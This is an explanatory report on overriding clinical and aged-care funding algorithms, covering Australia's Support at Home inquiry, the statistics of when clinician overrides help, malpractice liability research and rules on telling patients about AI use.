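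The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began investigating the assessments in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported at the time that he was examining the complaints, not the algorithm. For his report of 26 October, he didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

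The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, did find that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had defended the system by citing its 2023 trial and consultations, but he found that these concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also concluded that officials had not understood important parts of their own legal framework and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

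Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce people's results. He also found that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. The first was to provide plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules behind automated decisions. The second was to have a body monitor and audit those decisions.

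The ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. But he also found that the department hadn't checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An override is worth having only if the person using it knows enough to improve on the algorithm, so the department would need to make those checks first.

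The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate, goes further than the Ombudsman. The Inspector-General, who monitors the aged care system, accepts that the algorithm is meant to make assessments consistent, but argues that it and other features of the programme also ration access to care and limit government spending. The department has said that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out fairly. These views overlap, because any method of sharing out a limited budget is a form of rationing. The disagreement is over whether the government should have said it was rationing care, and whether people who get too little can do anything about it.

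The Senate committee recommended in November that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (26 November 2026). Its interim report urged the government to change the law immediately. Assessors still couldn't change a result at that point. The government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

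### What a funding tool can show about treatment

The Australian case is a good argument against banning overrides entirely. The department had left assessors no ordinary way to deal with an unusual applicant, so within a year it had to add an editing function, an exception for one disease and a promise of escalation. A hospital that forbade doctors to depart from a sepsis score would probably run into the same problem sooner, because its patients would get sicker while they waited for permission.

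But the case can't show that patients do better when clinicians overrule a tool about treatment. No inquiry compared the health of people whose funding level was set by an assessor with that of people whose level was set by the algorithm. A funding level also isn't right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is. If a doctor diagnoses sepsis despite a low score from a tool, blood tests and the patient's progress will often show whether the doctor was right. If an assessor thinks someone should have level 5 and the algorithm gives level 3, the right level depends partly on how much help the country has decided to pay for.

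An override that gets Ruth antibiotics doesn't normally deprive another patient of them. But more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help from Support at Home at the end of June, so an override that gives one person a higher level could make someone else wait longer. The government's case for consistency is therefore much stronger for funding than for most treatment.

### When clinicians reject good advice

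Clinicians who are free to override a tool will sometimes override it when it is right. Drug alerts are the usual example, because clinicians reject so many of them. But a high rejection rate doesn't show how many of those rejections were justified. To find that out, someone has to check each override against the patient's records.

Even a count of right and wrong overrides can mislead. In the earlier illustration of the first Epic sepsis score, 157 of the 180 alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed all 180 without reading them would be right 87 per cent of the time, but she would have ignored all 23 patients with sepsis whom the score had correctly flagged.

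The Google chatbot trial by Vedadi and colleagues provides more direct evidence that clinicians can make good work worse. When the reviewing doctors' edits changed the quality of the diagnosis, they lowered it about three times out of four. This was only one small trial with actors as patients, but it suggests that a doctor's corrections don't always help.

To judge whether overrides help overall, researchers need to compare the clinician alone, the tool alone, and the two together. Many trials leave out the tool alone. The neurosurgeons mentioned earlier did better with an AI prediction, at 87.7 per cent accuracy, than without one, which shows that the prediction helped them. Whether their overrides helped depends on how accurate the software would have been by itself. If it would have scored 95 per cent, the surgeons' disagreements with it did more harm than good, but if it would have scored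 80 per cent, they did more good than harm.

The AICare study allows all three comparisons for eight of its clinicians. They got about 25 of 40 cases right by themselves and 29 with the tool. The tool alone, at 80 per cent accuracy, would have got 32. So the clinicians did better with the tool, but they don't seem to have improved on its accuracy. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The shortfall against the tool alone came from the three juniors, some of whom probably rejected its output when it was right.

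It is still unsafe to follow a tool every time. In the planted-error experiments, clinicians made the opposite mistake and accepted outputs they should have rejected. The same doctor can easily make both mistakes, so telling her to trust the tool more, or less, will reduce one but increase the other.

### Choosing when to override

Suppose a clinician and a tool disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 60 of them and the clinician about the other 40. She will get 60 decisions right if she always follows the tool, and 40 if she always overrides it.

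Now suppose she overrides the tool for 50 of the patients and is right about 35 of them. She has wrongly rejected 15 of its 60 correct outputs, which leaves 45 in place. Her correct decisions total 35 plus 45, or 80. That is 20 more than the tool alone, even though the tool is right more often than she is without it.

She managed this because she chose her cases well. If she had picked the 50 patients at random, only about 20 of her overrides would have been right, and her total would have been about 50, which is worse than if she had never overridden the tool.

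Each correct override adds one correct decision to the tool's total, and each mistaken one removes one. Overriding therefore beats always following the tool if more than half of the overrides are right, however accurate the tool is. A very accurate tool does leave fewer errors to correct. The number of overrides also matters. A cautious clinician who overrides only ten times and is right nine times ends up with 68 correct decisions. Her overrides are more reliable than those of her colleague who scored 80, but her total is lower because she leaves many more of the tool's errors uncorrected.

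So accuracy over all cases is a poor guide to who should make the final decision. A hospital could learn more by having another clinician judge a sample of disagreements without knowing which answer came from the tool. It could then let staff override the tool freely in the kinds of cases where they are usually right, and ask for a second opinion where they usually aren't.

The halfway mark is right only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and they often don't. If leaving Ruth's sepsis untreated would be ten times as harmful as giving her antibiotics she didn't need, her doctor should override a low score even if, without a further test, the doctor would be right only one time in ten. The break-even point is one in 11. The doctor would need to be right more than ten times in 11 to withhold antibiotics despite a high score. A sensible hospital might let any nurse or doctor override a low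 score at once, but ask for a senior opinion before anyone dismisses a high one.

The Australian bill is similarly one-sided, since it allows overrides only when the tool has underestimated someone's needs. That protects applicants from the more dangerous error. However, a mistaken increase disadvantages people further down the queue, whom the assessor never meets.

To find out whether its assessors would be right more than half the time, the department could have them record their own choice of level before running the algorithm for a few months, without affecting applicants' funding. A panel of clinicians could then judge a sample of the disagreements, and the department could track which applicants ended up in hospital or residential care. If it had run the algorithm alongside human decisions for a while, as Taylor Fry thought prudent, it could have collected much of this evidence before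 the algorithm decided anyone's funding.

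## Who is blamed when a clinician follows or rejects the tool?

The break-even figures above count only harm to the patient. A doctor who disagrees with a tool may also worry about what will happen to her if she is wrong. If the patient is harmed and sues, the case will usually depend on whether the doctor was negligent.

A doctor can make a wrong decision without being negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the tests that English courts use. The patient must prove that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the harm. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor meets the standard if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. So a court will ask whether a competent doctor could reasonably have made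 the same decision with the same information, not just whether the doctor or the software was right.

| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician rejects the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | The patient normally gets the right care and has nothing to sue over | The patient may come to harm, and the clinician must explain why she rejected good advice |
| **Tool is wrong** | The patient may come to harm, and the clinician must explain why she accepted bad advice | The patient normally gets the right care and has nothing to sue over |

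Clinicians get no legal credit for correctly overriding the tool. Ruth's doctor rejected a wrong score and treated her in time, so no court will hear about her case. But if the same doctor dismisses a correct alert next month and the patient dies, the family can sue.

Suppose Ruth's doctor had followed the low score and Ruth had died. Berz argues that relying on a tool will normally count as reasonable if a body such as NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, has recommended it. That defence is weaker if the doctor uses the tool outside its intended purpose or on a group of patients it hasn't been validated for, or if other evidence contradicts the output. Ruth was newly confused and breathing fast, so her doctor would have struggled to defend doing nothing. A doctor whose patient had no such signs would have a much better defence.

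Doctors who reject correct advice have some protection too. Berz concludes that they currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, even from software that outperforms the average doctor, because it may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. In her view, such a duty could arise only if the tool is lawfully approved, suitable for the patient and backed by a body like NICE, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. Even then, the doctor could reject the output for a good reason, such as the patient being unlike those the tool was designed for, but not because of unease alone. Berz is applying old cases to new technology, so judges may disagree.

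### What mock jurors decided

In American malpractice trials, lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who used AI. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020, well before most people had used a chatbot, and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks.

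Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

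*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment, with 1,202 American adults in the final analysis. The table gives the Americans' average ratings from both experiments.

| Dose the patient received | Followed the AI, 2020 | Rejected the AI, 2020 | Followed the AI, 2023 | Rejected the AI, 2023 |
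|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, the doctor's rating was 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised her rating by only 0.68 points. In 2023, following the AI raised it by just 0.42 points. It isn't clear why the effect shrank, because public attitudes to AI may have changed, but the second experiment also worded its question differently.

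Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Respondents gave an average rating of 6.03 to a doctor who accepted a standard recommendation and 5.31, their lowest rating, to one who rejected it. They were more forgiving than the American public, who also gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice.

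A radiology study more closely tests the two situations that lead to lawsuits. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people the case of a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some read about a missed brain bleed, and others about a missed abnormality in the chest. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the group sizes as 652 and 682.

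In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. People were more likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with a correct AI than for agreeing with a wrong one.

A radiologist who wanted to protect herself would have good reason to report whatever the AI flagged, even if she thought it was nothing. The patient might then have an unnecessary scan or biopsy, but nobody could accuse the radiologist of ignoring a warning. The experiment didn't include a patient harmed by an unnecessary test, so it can't show how jurors would treat that mistake.

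Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told about the AI's errors. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". If he is right, a hospital that measures its tools' errors also gathers evidence that could help its clinicians in court.

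Blame also depends on how the radiologist works with the AI. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 282 participants again considered a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The extra reading didn't help the patient, but it gave jurors a reason to think the radiologist had been careful.

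These experiments are better evidence of what clinicians have reason to fear than of how often they would lose in court. Real trials differ from all of them because jurors hear from opposing experts and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury, and in England a judge rather than a jury decides the case.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Clinicians in Britain seem to expect blame whether they follow the tool or reject it. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), NHS clinicians held mock consultations about diabetes or childbirth using a simulated AI tool. Both they and the actors who played their patients worried about disagreements between clinician and tool, and everyone agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. That overstates the law, because *Bolam* protects a doctor who makes a reasonable mistake,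 but clinicians will act on what they believe the law to be.

There are practical reasons for the belief. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Under NHS guidance, a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. However, she didn't choose the training data, and may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declares himself "a potential liability sink" under competing interests.)

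Their argument depends on which defendant is easiest to sue. To win a product liability claim against the developer, a patient has to identify a defect in the software and prove that it caused the harm, which may take a great deal of expert evidence. Software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product under British product liability law, which dates from 1987. When software comes with a machine, the court judges whether the product was defective when it was supplied, so the law may not cover a faulty update.

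A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Her employer normally pays, because it is automatically liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work, but the patient must first show that the clinician was at fault. A court may therefore find the clinician negligent even if she pays none of the damages. In theory, she could ask the developer to contribute, but she would have to prove that the developer was liable too, and its contract may rule out such claims.

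Lawton and colleagues predict that many clinicians will refuse the risk and turn the tool off. The juror experiments suggest that others will go along with the tool to be safe. Neither reaction helps a hospital find a faulty tool.

One remedy Lawton and colleagues discuss is an insurance scheme in which developers and clinicians share the cost of harm. Another is to change what the tool does. For a diabetic patient, it could show predicted blood results and heart-attack risk under each treatment instead of recommending insulin. The patient and doctor would then choose, and the doctor would be answering for a decision she had actually made, although somebody would still have to answer for a wrong prediction.

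### Should clinicians still have to answer for the decision?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that requiring clinicians to review AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It describes a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to reassure him and document her reasons for not doing a biopsy, and she risks a claim for delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. Agreeing with the tool is therefore quicker and legally safer for her, even if her own judgment is better.

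Lawton and colleagues are mainly concerned with who is liable, but the BMJ article is also about who has to keep patients safe. The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this assumes that a busy clinician can care for patients and also reliably catch a complex system's mistakes. The planted-error experiments support them. If most doctors miss a given error, their review is a weak safety check, but everyone else can still blame them for missing it.

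The reply is that clinicians must remain answerable for decisions they control. The California Hospital Association says in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), a set of talking points for its members, that clinicians "hold full authority over care decisions". Berz also accepts that clinicians are ultimately accountable, and writes that AI "does not relieve the doctor of the burden" of giving a judgment. If Ruth's doctor had ignored her confusion and fast breathing, her family shouldn't lose their claim because software had made the same mistake. A doctor who knows she will have to explain her decision also has a reason to examine the patient.

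However, the reply assumes that the clinician had some real control over the decision. Ruth's doctor did, because she could examine Ruth and order a blood test. But a doctor who gets no alert about a patient with no obvious symptoms has no reason to suspect an error. Blaming that doctor for the miss won't help the next one catch it, whereas the developer or the hospital might have found the fault by testing the tool. It seems fairer to hold clinicians responsible for errors they had the time and evidence to catch, and the developer or hospital responsible for the rest.

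Berz's proposal goes some way towards this. Doctors would need to know a tool's purpose, where its data came from and where it performs badly, and have a reason they can understand for each output, before their hospital could expect them to use it. She aims to shift part of the burden of justification to those who design, approve and endorse the tools. If they haven't supplied this information, a court shouldn't blame a doctor merely for declining to follow the tool.

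Berz would also let courts draw conclusions from missing records. In *Keefe*, a case about noise at work, the employer had not carried out the noise assessments required by law, so the court took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence. She suggests that a court could also view a patient's evidence more favourably if a hospital deleted a tool's outputs when it had a duty to keep them. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, deployers will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

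Berz says a doctor may be liable if she doesn't investigate an explanation that contradicts the tool's output, such as a heatmap that highlights a part of the scan unrelated to the diagnosis. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw heatmaps still did much worse when the model was biased. This part of the proposal could therefore lead a court to blame a doctor for failing to understand an explanation that most of her colleagues wouldn't have understood either.

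The proposal also concerns how courts should judge the doctor's conduct, and doesn't fully work out how to divide the damages. Berz mentions compensation without proof of fault as an option when nobody can establish who caused the harm, but thinks such broad changes would probably need legislation.

### The superseding-cause defence

Californian legislators tried to change the division of blame by removing a defence that a developer or hospital could use against an injured patient. For example, a developer might carelessly fail to test its sepsis score on people who take beta blockers. The score then misses sepsis in one of these patients, the doctor accepts the low result, and the patient dies.

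The family sues the developer and has to show that the developer's carelessness helped to cause the death. The developer can argue that, even if it was careless, the doctor's failure to override the score was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between the carelessness and the harm. If the court agrees, the developer owes nothing, and the family has to recover its losses from the doctor or the hospital.

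A superseding-cause defence differs from an argument about shared blame. If a jury thought the developer was 60 per cent at fault and the doctor 40 per cent, the developer could use the doctor's share to argue that it should bear less of the blame. A successful superseding-cause defence would remove the developer's 60 per cent as well.

The defence usually depends on whether the later mistake was foreseeable. A developer might say it expected doctors to check every score, as its instructions told them to. The family could cite the experiments in which doctors missed planted errors as evidence that the doctor's mistake was predictable. The defence may therefore fail quite often, but the family would still have to pay lawyers and experts to defeat it.

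AB 2575, the bill that also dealt with retaliation, would have banned this use of the defence. According to CalMatters, the ban applied to anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" the tool, so it covered hospitals as well as software companies. Under the bill text in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, these defendants could still have disputed causation and foreseeability, or presented evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. The family could still have sued the doctor. The clause dealt only with a failure to override the tool, so it would not have helped a doctor who had rejected a correct output.

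The California Nurses Association (2026) said the bill would stop developers and deployers from "being able to scapegoat a human health care worker". The opposing coalition called the bill's liability provisions overly restrictive. The California Medical Association was a member, even though the clause would have made it harder for software companies to put all the blame on doctors. The medical association objected to much else in the bill, and a doctor who runs her own practice may also have selected the tool.

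California's Civil Code already bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the sepsis case, the developer couldn't escape liability by saying that the software had acted on its own, but could still say that the doctor should have stopped the software.

AB 2575 would have closed that gap, but Newsom vetoed the whole bill. Holland & Knight report two reasons for the veto, and neither concerned this clause. Legislators could reintroduce the clause by itself, but for now developers and hospitals can still use the defence.

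## What must patients be told?

Ruth, the patient with the misleading sepsis score, could have gone home without learning that software had scored her. Patients in her position might want to know whether AI played a part in their care, whether their clinician disagreed with it, whether a faulty output harmed them, and whether a fault discovered years later may have affected them. Most of the new AI laws deal only with telling patients that AI played a part. The duty to tell patients about harm comes from older rules that don't mention AI.

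| Rules | AI played a part | Clinician and tool disagreed | A fault caused harm | A fault came to light later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 | Yes, for AI-written messages that no clinician has reviewed | No | No | No |
| Texas's SB 1188 and HB 149 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for some high-risk tools | Possibly, if the patient asks for an explanation | No | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, for decisions that no human really makes | No | No | No |
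| England's duty of candour | Only as part of explaining an incident | No | Yes, if the harm is serious enough | Yes, once the provider knows of the harm |

### Notice that AI played a part

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025 (National Law Review). It applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. These communications must include a disclaimer that AI generated them (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024) and explain how to contact a human provider or employee (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

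The law makes a large exception for messages that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed, which need no disclaimer. The exception makes sense if review makes the draft the clinician's own message. But most doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted replies. Under AB 3030, patients could have received those faulty replies with no sign that AI had written them. The law also doesn't cover a sepsis score or an AI tool that reads images, because neither generates messages to patients.

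Texas has gone further, with two laws. SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Under the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, diagnostic use includes recommending a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's record, so a sepsis score would probably qualify. Practitioners who break this law face financial penalties, and repeat offenders can lose their licences, according to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, a guide for doctors from the malpractice insurer TMLT. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI use when they first provide a service or treatment, or afterwards in an emergency, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

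A Texas clinic could probably comply by adding a few sentences to the forms patients read at their first visit. A patient would then learn that the clinic uses AI, but not which of her results came from it or whether it works well for people like her. Other states have passed laws on AI in care, and many state bills address disclosure, according to the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*.

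Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require hospitals and other deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help to make decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or rights.

The Act's notice duty and right to an explanation apply only to the high-risk uses it lists, such as emergency triage. Software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on the list, so a patient whose scan it misread may be entitled to neither. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) presents the right to an explanation more broadly, as covering high-risk medical AI in general. The notice duty won't start until December 2027, and the right to an explanation will probably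 have little effect before then because it depends on the same list.

A patient in the EU might rely on the GDPR instead. It gives people safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including a right to information about the logic involved. But Ankolekar points out that a clinician normally makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation.

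The courts may narrow that gap. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by a company was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A patient could make the same argument about a tool whose output staff almost always follow, but she would need evidence of how staff use it.

### Do patients want to know?

In the Bristol pilot, 32 of the 42 respondents thought it essential or important that patients know when clinicians use AI. Fewer thought it essential or important to ask for consent beforehand (26) or to let patients with capacity refuse (27). Smith and Ives found two views in the comments. One respondent wanted to know who made the AI, whether it had a history of safety problems, and how it had contributed to decisions about her care. Another thought that patients don't need to hear about every tool a professional uses.

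A general notice would satisfy some respondents, one of whom suggested a blanket statement that healthcare uses AI. Consent is harder because patients who refuse AI need an alternative. "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" asked one respondent. Another worried that radiologists might lose the skill to read scans unaided, so that a patient who refused AI would get worse care. There was also a concern that hospitals would use consent to shift responsibility onto patients. A hospital that can't offer care without AI would do better to tell patients so than to ask for their consent.

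Clinicians raised similar problems in Houston. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online focus groups with 19 people who worked with or had an interest in medical AI. Patient advocates and ethicists mostly favoured telling patients about AI use, especially when it contributed to a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a portal message. Clinicians worried that notices would overwhelm patients and take time from their care. One provider couldn't think of a way to switch off some of the models, and asked whether a patient who objected would have to go elsewhere.

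Ulizio and colleagues contrast the clinicians' reluctance with other research in which most patients supported disclosure. The difference is plausible, because clinicians would have to do the explaining. But only five of the 19 participants were providers, and they were asked different questions from the patients in the other studies. The focus groups are better evidence of why clinicians might object than of how many do.

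One idea from the discussion was to scale disclosure to how directly AI affects the decision or the communication with the patient. Clinicians would disclose AI-written notes and portal messages, but not a risk calculator or a quick search with an AI reference tool. This would spare patients a long list of software, but it gives too much weight to the uses of AI they can see. A wrong sepsis score can do far more harm than a badly drafted message, and patients can't find out about the score unless they are told. Texas doctors might also break SB 1188 by not disclosing a calculator that recommends treatment.

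Telling patients that AI was involved can reduce their trust even when the advice is good. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed about 2,280 people answers to medical questions and varied only the stated source. When people thought AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, they rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). Their respondents tended to prefer the AI-drafted replies but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written them.

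So hospitals have some reason to fear that a notice will put patients off sound advice. That doesn't justify hiding the AI, since a patient who trusts a message only because she thinks a doctor wrote it has misplaced her trust. The experiments also used hypothetical cases and didn't test whether a notice helps patients catch mistakes. A notice might well help with an AI-drafted note, because the patient can check it against what she remembers saying, but she has little to check a scan result against.

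### A right to contest the diagnosis

A notice is more useful if the patient can act on it. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that patients should have a right to contest a diagnosis that involves AI, and that the purpose of explaining the AI is to make this possible. In their view, the patient needs information that lets her say what might be wrong, not just permission to disagree.

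They divide the right into four dimensions, with 13 pieces of information between them.

| What the patient can contest | What she could ask to know | What the right protects |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Which data the tool used, and where they came from | Her privacy, and her safety if the data are wrong |
| Bias | What data the developer trained it on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias it has had | Fair treatment |
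| Performance | How accurate it is, how anyone tested that, which inputs mattered most, what the alternatives were, and what would lead to a new decision | Protection from misdiagnosis |
| Division of labour | What the AI did, what the professionals did, and who is responsible | Protection from badly organised care |

In the workshop's example, a skin-screening tool rates a melanoma on darker skin as low concern. The patient can't inspect the software, but she can ask what pictures the developer trained it on. If they mostly show lighter skin, she has a good reason to ask a dermatologist to look again. Ploug and Holm also think that a patient who can show a plausible risk of bias should be able to have it investigated in her own case, for example by changing some inputs to see whether the result changes.

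A patient can't question AI advice if she thinks a doctor made the assessment, so Ploug and Holm say the right to contest such advice creates a duty to tell every patient when a professional has used it. They say clinicians must provide the other information only if the patient contests the advice, which they expect few people to do. Clinicians could therefore give everyone a short notice and keep the long explanation for those who want it. This largely answers the complaint that disclosure would take up too much of every appointment.

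Someone must still have answers ready for patients. Ploug and Holm would make developers and hospitals responsible for this, and would have hospitals train staff to help patients judge whether they have grounds to object. A good model card would include much of the information on bias and performance, but some American hospitals will find model cards harder to get once the federal requirement ends.

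Ploug and Holm say contestability needn't make a tool less accurate, because it doesn't require anyone to follow every step of the calculation. That is true of every item on their list except the inputs that mattered most to a particular result. Ankolekar notes that methods for reconstructing a complex model's reasoning can produce plausible explanations that don't match what the model did. A patient might then contest the explanation without addressing the real error.

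The patient may also not understand the answer. Ankolekar describes a scan on which the software gives a lung nodule an 87 per cent probability of cancer. The patient asks why the computer thinks so, but the radiologist has only the number and a heatmap. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the tool recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it performs badly and what the alternatives are. If the 87 per cent is well calibrated, the radiologist can say that about 87 in 100 nodules with that score are cancerous, and that a biopsy would show whether this one is. The patient would probably find that more useful than an explanation of how the software works.

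Another objection is that patients have no equivalent list of questions for a human doctor, whose reasoning can also be obscure. Ploug and Holm accept that patients should be able to contest a doctor's diagnosis too. The questions would have to differ, since those about training data don't apply to doctors. Ploug and Holm say little about who would settle the dispute if the hospital stood by its diagnosis.

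### When the clinician disagrees with the tool

None of the AI laws above expressly requires a clinician who rejects an AI tool's output to tell the patient. But the ordinary law of consent may sometimes require her to discuss the tool's recommendation. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch* (2023), it added that a doctor need only offer the alternatives she considers reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support her view.

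Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a thyroid specialist who disagrees with the AI's warning about a lump. If a biopsy is a reasonable option, she should discuss it with the patient. If no responsible doctor would offer one, the AI's warning alone probably doesn't oblige her to discuss it. It is less clear whether she has to say that software raised the possibility.

Patients may find it unsettling to hear that their clinician disagreed with an AI tool. For a project funded by the Medical Protection Society's research foundation, a patient panel reviewed six scenarios in which a clinician used AI. The panel said that a disagreement would leave them unsure whom to believe and could reduce their confidence in the clinician. They also wondered what the AI was for if the clinician was going to ignore it. A panel can't show how patients in general would react, and imagining a disagreement is different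 from hearing a doctor explain one. But a doctor who expects patients to be unsettled may follow the tool just to avoid an awkward conversation.

Clinicians still have good reasons to tell a patient that they disagree with the AI. She may know something that settles the disagreement, such as a drug missing from her record, or she may want a second opinion. She may also find the rejected output in her notes later and wonder why nobody mentioned it.

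Telling patients about every disagreement would be excessive, though. In the earlier illustration of the first Epic sepsis score, 157 of every 1,000 inpatients triggered a false alert. Spending five minutes explaining each one would take about 13 hours of staff time and frighten many people who didn't have sepsis. A better rule would be to mention a disagreement when it leaves the patient with a real choice, when the patient might help to resolve it, or when the clinician remains in serious doubt. Under that rule, the thyroid specialist should tell her patient about the flag, but a nurse who has examined a patient and found that an alert was obviously false need not mention it.

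### When a faulty output causes harm

Suppose Ruth's doctor had accepted the low score, and Ruth had spent two weeks in intensive care. In England the hospital would have a statutory duty of candour. The duty has applied to NHS trusts since 2014 and to other registered providers, including GP practices, since 2015. Scotland and Wales have their own versions.

The duty covers an unintended or unexpected incident during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or could cause death or harm above a set threshold. For NHS trusts, the threshold is moderate harm. As soon as reasonably practicable, the hospital must tell the patient, or someone acting for her, what it knows about the incident. It must also apologise, offer support and say what further enquiries it will make. It must then write to her and share the results of those enquiries.

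The law doesn't mention AI, but it requires the hospital to give a true account of all the facts it knows. If the hospital knows that the score was wrong and that the doctor relied on it, it should tell Ruth both things. It doesn't have to prove negligence first. It would have a weak argument if it claimed that the miss wasn't "unexpected" because a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity is expected to miss one patient in ten. Nobody meant to leave Ruth untreated or expected the score to miss her in particular.

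Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty of candour under their regulators' guidance. The duty covers distress as well as harm, but they can use their judgement about whether to tell a patient about a near miss. In the original story, Ruth's doctor caught the problem in time and could reasonably have decided either way. If the doctor had mentioned it, Ruth would at least have learned that beta blockers can make the score misleading, which might help her next time she is in hospital.

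The hospital can tell Ruth that her treatment was late and that the score is under investigation before it has a complete explanation. Uncertainty about the cause is the usual argument against early disclosure, because a hospital that blames the software on the first day may have to retract that claim if an investigation finds that someone entered the wrong pulse. Fear of a lawsuit is also a poor reason for silence. In England and Wales, an apology doesn't by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

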